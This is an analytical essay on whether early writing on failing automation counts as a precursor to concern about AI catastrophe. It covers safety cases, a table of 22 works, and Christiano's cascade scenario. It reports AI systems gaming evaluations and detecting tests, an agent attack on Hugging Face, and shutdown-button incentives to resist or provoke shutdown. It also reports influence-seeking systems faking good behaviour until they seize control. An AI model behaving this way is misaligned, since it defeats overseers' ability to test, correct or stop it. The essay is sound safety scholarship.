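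An ordinary coding error can give a system the wrong goal. Researchers at OpenAI were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while tidying the code. The system trained overnight and learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The Therac-25 also had coding errors, but those made it fail at its task, while this one trained the system to become good at the opposite of its intended task.

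Hendrycks and colleagues treat both literatures as writing about catastrophic risk, but they distinguish the two dangers and give rogue AI its own section. They write that the other hazards occur with many risky technologies, while systems that pursue goals against people's interests are unique to AI.

### The safety case

AI developers have also borrowed the safety case from safety engineering. A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its use to safety-critical industries, including aerospace and nuclear power. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, British regulators began to require a safety case for every offshore installation.

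Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for something similar in 2023. They wanted companies to bear the burden of proof by making a positive argument for safety before training began, with predictions of the new system's capabilities and plans for monitoring it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly proposed the engineers' safety case as one way for developers to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that safety cases could also support the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies had made in 2024, but acknowledged that questions about the method remained open.

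OpenAI publicly took up the idea of safety cases after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable. The influence is explicit here, since OpenAI named the industries it was copying.

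The borrowed document changed considerably when it was adapted for AI. An aircraft maker usually argues about a finished design under known conditions, while OpenAI would have to argue about a model that is still changing and whose eventual abilities are unknown. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines also tell developers to check whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders in case training teaches the model to disguise it. They also tell developers to store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Ordinary engineering has little need for the first two precautions, because a reactor cannot detect an inspection and change how it runs. Those precautions make sense for a system that might work around its overseers, which is the danger that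 Yudkowsky and Omohundro described.

By 18 November OpenAI reported further progress. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and describes several layers of protection, so that the failure of one need not be disastrous. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is the company's own account, and adopting safety cases is easier than writing convincing ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the September guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

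Some safety engineers have reservations about safety cases or about how alignment researchers use them. In a 2011 paper, "The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation", Leveson warned that people arguing that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York find significant limitations in how alignment researchers have adapted the safety case, and want them to draw more fully on established assurance methods.

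Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety researchers, doubts in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that those methods will work for very capable systems. An engineer first draws a boundary between the system and its environment, Long explains, and then specifies the conditions in which the system will operate. If the boundary is too narrow, the argument misses risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the designer has to deal with risks that nobody on the project can control. Long argues that with advanced AI, these steps run into unsolved questions about what an agent is.

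The attack on Hugging Face shows why it is difficult to decide where to draw the boundary. Drawing it around a single agent would have left out the cooperation that made the attack possible, while including everything the agents might reach would have taken in much of the internet, which OpenAI does not control.

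## Whether a joint count inflates the record or a separate count hides continuity

AI developers now use the safety case, which they took from aviation and nuclear power, but they started long after 2006, so their adoption of it cannot show whether the older engineers belong in the record of concern about AI catastrophe. That depends on the counting rule, and applying several rules to the same texts shows how much the count changes.

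### Twenty-two texts under three rules

The table rates 22 works from before January 2006 against the six criteria for a precursor. It leaves out Omohundro's paper because it came out in 2008. Under "Mechanism", *goal* means that a machine outmatches people while pursuing an aim they do not share. *Failure* means that a machine does its task badly, or that people cannot judge whether to trust it. A dash means no, and "part" means the case is doubtful.

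| Text | Names AI | Global harm | Mechanism | Meant to warn | Influence | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1951) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Part | – | – |
| Wiener (1960) | Part | Yes | Both | Yes | – | Yes |
| Samuel (1960) | Part | Denied | Denied | – | – | Yes |
| Good (1965) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Good (1970) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Yes | – | Yes |
| Lukasiewicz (1974) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Yes | – | Yes |
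| Weizenbaum (1976) | Yes | Part | Failure | Yes | – | Part |
| Bainbridge (1983) | – | – | Failure | Yes | – | Yes |
| Michie and Kopec (1983) | Yes | Part | Failure | Yes | – | Part |
| Perrow (1984) | – | Part | Failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minsky (1984) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Yes | – | – |
| Parnas (1985) | Yes | Yes | Failure | Yes | – | Yes |
| Smith (1985) | Yes | Yes | Failure | Yes | – | Yes |
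| Borning (1987) | Yes | Yes | Failure | Yes | – | Yes |
| Moravec (1988) | Yes | Yes | Goal | – | Yes | Part |
| Leveson and Turner (1993) | – | – | Failure | Yes | – | Yes |
| Vinge (1993) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neumann (1995) | – | Part | Failure | Yes | – | Yes |
| Leslie (1996) | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | – | Yes |
| Yudkowsky (2001) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Yes | Yes | – |
| Bostrom (2002) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
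| Posner (2004) | Yes | Yes | Goal | Yes | – | Yes |
| **Clear cases** | 16 | 15 | 10 goal, 9 failure, 2 both | 18 | 6 | 16 |

A strict count includes only the works marked *goal* or *both*, for a total of 12. Seven of them are on the usual list of eight early works, and the other five are by Wiener, Lukasiewicz, Minsky, Leslie and Posner. The widest joint count adds all nine works marked *failure*, however small the harm, for a total of 21. The middle rule adds a work on failing automation only if the harm is global. The works by Parnas, Smith and Borning clearly qualify, which brings the total to 15. Including the four works marked "part" for global harm would bring it to 19.

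Samuel is in none of these totals, because a work counts here only if its author thought the outcome could happen. Moravec meets this test, although he looked forward to the outcome. Leslie's place in the strict count is doubtful, since people might willingly hand over to the machines he describes. Without him, the strict count is 11 and the other totals stay the same.

Other marks are also debatable. Weizenbaum, Michie and Kopec all touched on military computing without making a world war their main subject. Perrow put missile warning on his chart but wrote mostly about industrial accidents, and Neumann's forum grew out of the dispute over a missile shield but mostly collected smaller mishaps. The influence column is the least reliable, though none of the three rules uses it. It records only clear borrowing by later writers on AI catastrophe, and Wiener gets a dash because those who credited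 him in 2016 may have reached the idea without him. Requiring a clear yes on every criterion, with a wrong goal as the mechanism, would leave only Vinge and Bostrom.

The list is illustrative, not a sample. It includes works because somebody has proposed them for the record or because they are hard to classify, so the ratio of 12 to 21 doesn't show how much people wrote about each danger. Adding fifty issues of the RISKS Digest on faulty software would raise the widest joint count to 71 without adding anyone who feared a machine with a goal.

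### The case for separate counts

The argument for separate counts starts from how the harm happens. A faulty warning system could start a war by malfunctioning, whereas a machine with the wrong goal does harm by pursuing that goal effectively. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly divides current risks into accidents, in which people or AI systems cause harm without realising it, and misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. Another difference is that a warning computer has no use for self-preservation or power, whereas an agent with an innocuous goal may still find both useful, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues.

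An opponent could reply that the word *accident* covers both, as it does in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because nobody intends either. Even *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* refers to "loss-of-control accidents". But this usage classifies events by whether the designers intended them. Two machines can both act in ways their designers didn't intend and still behave very differently when someone tries to stop them, so the shared word doesn't refute the premise.

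Hägele and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, because they expect advanced AI to misbehave unpredictably more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. If they are right, the two mechanisms still differ, but the second is less common than Yudkowsky feared. That would be a good reason to read more Perrow and Leveson, but it would not mean that they had warned about the second mechanism.

The next premise is that remedies for malfunction don't work on a system that resists correction. One such remedy is redundancy, which depends on faults being unrelated. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm on one night in 100. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same night only once in 10,000 nights. If the same thing causes both false alarms, they will be wrong together once in 100 nights, and the second sensor adds no protection. A system that resists correction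 can look for a situation in which both safeguards fail.

AI safety researchers still use redundancy. Dung and Mai (2025) describe how the field has increasingly adopted "defense-in-depth", stacking several protections because no single one guarantees safety. They point out that its success depends on how far the protections fail under the same conditions. So the remedy carries over, but it is harder to keep the protections from failing together when the danger comes from a system that can study its own safeguards.

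Testing has a similar weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. An emergency stop also raises problems that it doesn't raise on an ordinary machine. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and co-authors about a system that maximises a score and has a shutdown button. The system will try to keep people away from the button if being shut down scores too low, and will provoke them into pressing it if being shut down scores too high. If the designers make the system indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever those risks turn out badly.

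Safety engineers have a good answer to part of this. They have always offered more than redundancy and testing, and Perrow and Leveson had already pointed out the limits of both. Engineers using Leveson's hazard analysis can list a machine that evades its operators as a possible cause of harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws on her work for this purpose.

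But analysts can list only the routes they think of, and a more capable machine may find others. Traditional safety engineers also assess a product for the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot, which needs different controls in a care home and in a factory. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single setting to assess. The premise is therefore true of redundancy and testing on their own, but only partly true of system safety.

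Separatists also say that most people who wrote about failing automation were not writing about global harm. Most writing about faulty aircraft, factories and medical machines was about the people in or near them. Seven of the table's nine works on failure deal with global harm at least in part, but works with some claim to be in the record were more likely to be included in the table.

It is fair to object that an author can explain how a disaster would happen without mentioning the largest version of it. AI Impacts lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a source on existential risk even though the paper concedes that the risk of larger accidents is "more difficult to gauge". But the paper does raise that risk, and gives it as a reason for developing a more general approach to safety. Leveson and Turner, by contrast, were explaining six overdoses. If a later reader applies their findings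 to a larger disaster, the concern about that disaster is the reader's.

Separatists conclude from these premises that a joint count credits people with a concern they did not hold. A bare total does this, but the table avoids it by recording the mechanism and scale for each of the 21 works it counts jointly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does something similar for present dangers by putting unreliable systems and loss of control under one heading, "Malfunctions", with a separate entry for each. But people repeat totals without the columns. Anyone who hears that 21 early works dealt with AI catastrophe will picture 21 authors who feared AI, even though one of the works is about a radiation machine.

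Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who work on everyday harms and those who work on catastrophic ones to cooperate much more closely and to have an equal hearing in politics. That may be a good reason to merge the two fields now, but it is irrelevant to what Bainbridge was worried about in 1983.

### The case for a joint count

Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, argue for continuity more bluntly than most. They begin with the 1979 death of Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant. A robot there was running too slowly, and his colleagues asked him to climb into a storage rack to help. The one-ton robot kept working in silence, hit him on the head and killed him.

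Their other cases include 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, and nine South African soldiers killed in 2007 by an automated anti-aircraft gun, possibly because of a software failure. They also cite more than 40 deaths that official estimates link to Tesla's Autopilot. They conclude that today's AI-related robot deaths "are no different from the robot accidents of the past".

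Schneier and Ottenheimer's essay connects old accidents to new ones, but a joint count also needs a link between accidents and catastrophe. They ask why anyone should worry about a theoretical superintelligence when there are more immediate problems, so they don't connect the robot deaths with the work of Good or Vinge. They list about a hundred deaths, whereas Bostrom and Cirkovic treat 10 million as a clear case of a global catastrophe. The essay supports treating an industrial robot as an ancestor of the self-driving car, but not treating a report on Williams's death as an early warning of AI catastrophe.

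One of their cases also shows how easily people confuse the two mechanisms. Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki plant in 1981 when the robot he had gone to inspect pushed him into another machine. Gabriel Hallevy, who wrote a book on AI and criminal law, described the malfunction as a decision, saying the robot had determined that pushing him was the most efficient way "to eliminate the threat". A factory robot of 1981 was almost certainly repeating a programmed movement and had no means of recognising a threat.

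A better argument for continuity is that writers on both dangers describe people who hand control to a machine and then cannot correct it in time. Wiener and Bainbridge both said this about fast machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it about AI agents, whose autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies Perrow's theory to AI, expects operators to understand less of a system as AI takes on more of its work, and so normal accidents to become more frequent.

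Those who favor separate counts can answer that extra time helps much more with unreliable automation than with a machine that has the wrong goal. With another hour, the officers on duty in June 1980 could have checked every sensor, and the danger would have nearly disappeared. When a machine has the wrong goal, an extra hour for its operators also gives the machine another hour to act. This answer is strong only when the machine can use the hour better than its operators can. Until then, both kinds of operator need much the same things: warning, slack and a way to intervene.

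Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find the continuity in organisations instead. They compare AI developers with the organisations behind Three Mile Island, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In their view, an organisation can complete its safety procedures in full and still cause a catastrophe, and AI companies face the same pressures however capable their systems become. That could explain how a company releases a faulty model or one with a wrong goal, but it could also explain how a company builds an unsafe aeroplane, as the 737 MAX case shows. The comparison is therefore a reason to study AI companies with the methods used on other dangerous industries, but a much weaker reason to count everyone who studies those industries as a writer on AI.

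Both literatures also discuss wrong specification. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky held up engineering as the standard. Civil engineers, he argued, need not predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry a 30-ton vehicle, because they only have to design one bridge that will, and they can leave a margin of safety. He feared that AI researchers would instead accumulate working algorithms without understanding the combined system, and would believe the result was friendly. Weizenbaum had described large programs in much the same terms thirty years earlier. Yudkowsky also compared the danger to somebody pressing a button while mistaken about what it does, a comparison that would suit an accident report.

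The objection is that specification is not equally important to both dangers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that people could lose control of an AI even if they specified its goal perfectly, because it might learn a different goal in training. An omission also has different effects in a system that searches for the best result. Leveson's reactor computer did not adjust the cooling water because nobody had told it to. A goal-directed system may use up whatever its makers forgot to protect, because that is the easiest way to reach its goal. Still, the engineers and the AI developers would have made the same mistake at the same stage, and both could look for it by asking what the specification leaves out. The premise is right that the dangers share one cause, but wrong if it means that they are the same from then on.

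### Christiano's cascade

Advocates of a joint count can also argue that recent accounts of AI catastrophe include failures by machines without goals. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, appears to be one such account. Christiano thought the usual picture, in which one malicious machine takes everybody by surprise, was probably wrong, and he described a slower decline in two parts.

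In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can easily measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, so automated policing drives down complaints, partly by hiding its own failures and giving people a false sense of security. People notice some of these problems and choose better measures. As society grows more complex, they need machines to notice problems and choose measures too, and those machines also pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

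The second part begins with training, in which developers try an enormous number of ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, then seeming well behaved becomes the best strategy for such a system. Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking systems would arise, but thought it very plausible that they would by default. Monitoring would catch them only as long as the monitors could outthink them.

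Systems that wanted influence would make themselves useful for as long as that gained them influence. Meanwhile, people would come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might make a few systems malfunction. Those failures would push the rest further from the conditions they were trained in, and they would fail in turn. Frightened people would also make mistakes. The systems that wanted influence would now gain more by controlling what came after the disaster than by continuing to cooperate.

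The chain of failures resembles a normal accident, and Christiano accepted that the two might be hard to tell apart while they were happening. The difference, he said, is that people would afterwards face powerful, influence-seeking systems that they probably could not remove. The scenario is therefore a poor example of failure without goals.

Many readers thought paulfchristiano's story involved no robot armies, partly because of his wording. Carl Shulman complained about this in the comments and cited a Vox article that described a breakdown of society followed by bad advice from persuasive machines. In reply, paulfchristiano agreed that "influence" probably gave the wrong idea, since he meant it to include control of the military, and granted that the second part "really is more like Terminator". A comment headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*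 corrects a similar misreading of the first part.

The post still gives some support to the case for continuity. Christiano saw no clear line between a system whose measure of success breaks down completely and one that was never pursuing that measure. He also found it hard to see how people could withstand such a cascade without a large effort to depend less on brittle machines. Perrow would have recommended the same effort whether or not the machines had goals of their own.

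The premise is true, but Christiano's scenario is poor evidence for it, and others fit it better. Turchin and Denkenberger allow for a global catastrophe before any AI starts to improve itself, and Maas and colleagues describe military AI that makes nuclear escalation more likely. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that people who think about superintelligence spend too little time on catastrophes caused by extreme incompetence. One of its examples is the reversed reward at OpenAI, which nobody caught during training because the team was asleep. In that case, though, the incompetence was human, and the machine learned its mistaken task well.

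Christiano's post also raises a problem for Schneier and Ottenheimer, who want regulators to learn from past deaths as they did from early air crashes. He thought that people who dealt well with small failures might never have a medium-sized one as a warning. Nobody can rely on learning from the first global catastrophe the way accident investigators learn from many crashes.

Supporters of a joint count conclude from all this that a separate count makes a change of emphasis look like a beginning. The dates in the table support only part of that conclusion. The strict count has one work from the 1950s, two from each of the next four decades and three from the 2000s, so it does not begin late. It leaves out the nine works on failure, six of which date from the 1980s, when computer scientists argued in print about missile defence, battle management and launch on warning. The exact numbers depend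 on which works are in the table, but that argument took place in the 1980s regardless.

### What is left of the sparseness claim

The claim that almost nothing had been written has at least four versions: two in Yudkowsky's draft, the broader claim about academic writing, and the remark about Friendly AI in the printed chapter. The numbers below include only clear cases from the table.

| Version | Strict count | Middle rule | Result |
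|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually no discussion in the technical literature | 6 | 9 | Survives the strict count, overstated under the middle rule |
| No major works to cite | 0, or 1 with Moravec | 0, or 1 with Moravec | Survives both |
| Almost no academic writing before about 2008 | 8 | 11 | Survives the strict count, doubtful under the middle rule |
| AI researchers did not treat Friendly AI as their problem | 0 | 0 | Survives both, with an exception outside the table |

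The widest joint count has no column because it cannot test any of these four claims. All four concern a global catastrophe or a way to prevent one, but the last works added to that count, by Bainbridge and by Leveson and Turner, concern neither. Anyone who cites the total of 21 against Yudkowsky is therefore answering a claim he did not make.

On the strict count, the technical literature contains Wiener's article, both of Good's pieces, and those by Lukasiewicz, Vinge and Bostrom. Six works in 45 years, plus a section of Russell and Norvig's textbook and a denial by Samuel, can fairly count as "virtually no discussion". The middle rule adds only Parnas, Smith and Borning, but they matter more than their number suggests because the critics of military computing read one another and some of the people they criticised replied. The papers Yudkowsky had found were brief and unconnected. If *artificial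 intelligence* has its 1980s meaning and an accidental nuclear war counts, there was a discussion, though AI was a small part of it, and Yudkowsky's wording is too strong.

The claim about major works is safer. Leslie and Posner wrote substantial books on catastrophe, but AI is one subject among several in each. This is also true of *Our Final Century* by the astronomer Martin Rees, which was sceptical. Burden and colleagues quote his view that Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were on or beyond "the visionary fringe". Yudkowsky's long report is not a convincing exception, since he later regarded most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. The middle rule adds no better candidate. Borning's piece is an article, Perrow's and Neumann's books are not about AI, and Weizenbaum's is only partly about harm on this scale.

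For academic writing in general, Leslie and Posner bring the strict count to eight. Parnas, Smith and Borning bring it to 11, and Perrow and Neumann would bring it to 13 if their marks for global harm changed from doubtful to clear. "Almost no" has no exact cutoff, but eight works over half a century are easily few enough. With 11 or 13, the phrase would mislead a reader who did not know that it left out the nuclear debate.

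The printed chapter's version of the claim is the hardest to refute by counting earlier work, because the engineers' remedies addressed a different problem. Slower weapons, readable programs and better interlocks do not give a machine good motives. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* does address motives, but it does not refute his complaint that other people neglected the subject. The clearest exception is Hibbard, a computer scientist who proposed a way to give machines good motives in 2001, and Yudkowsky attacks his proposal in the same chapter.

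A list like this one can refute these claims more easily than confirm them. One major work from before 2006 on AI as a global risk would refute the claim that there were none. But a short list of technical papers cannot show that there was virtually no discussion, because it may omit papers that nobody thought to include. Those papers are most likely to be in older engineering journals, since the people who compiled histories of AI safety mostly looked elsewhere.
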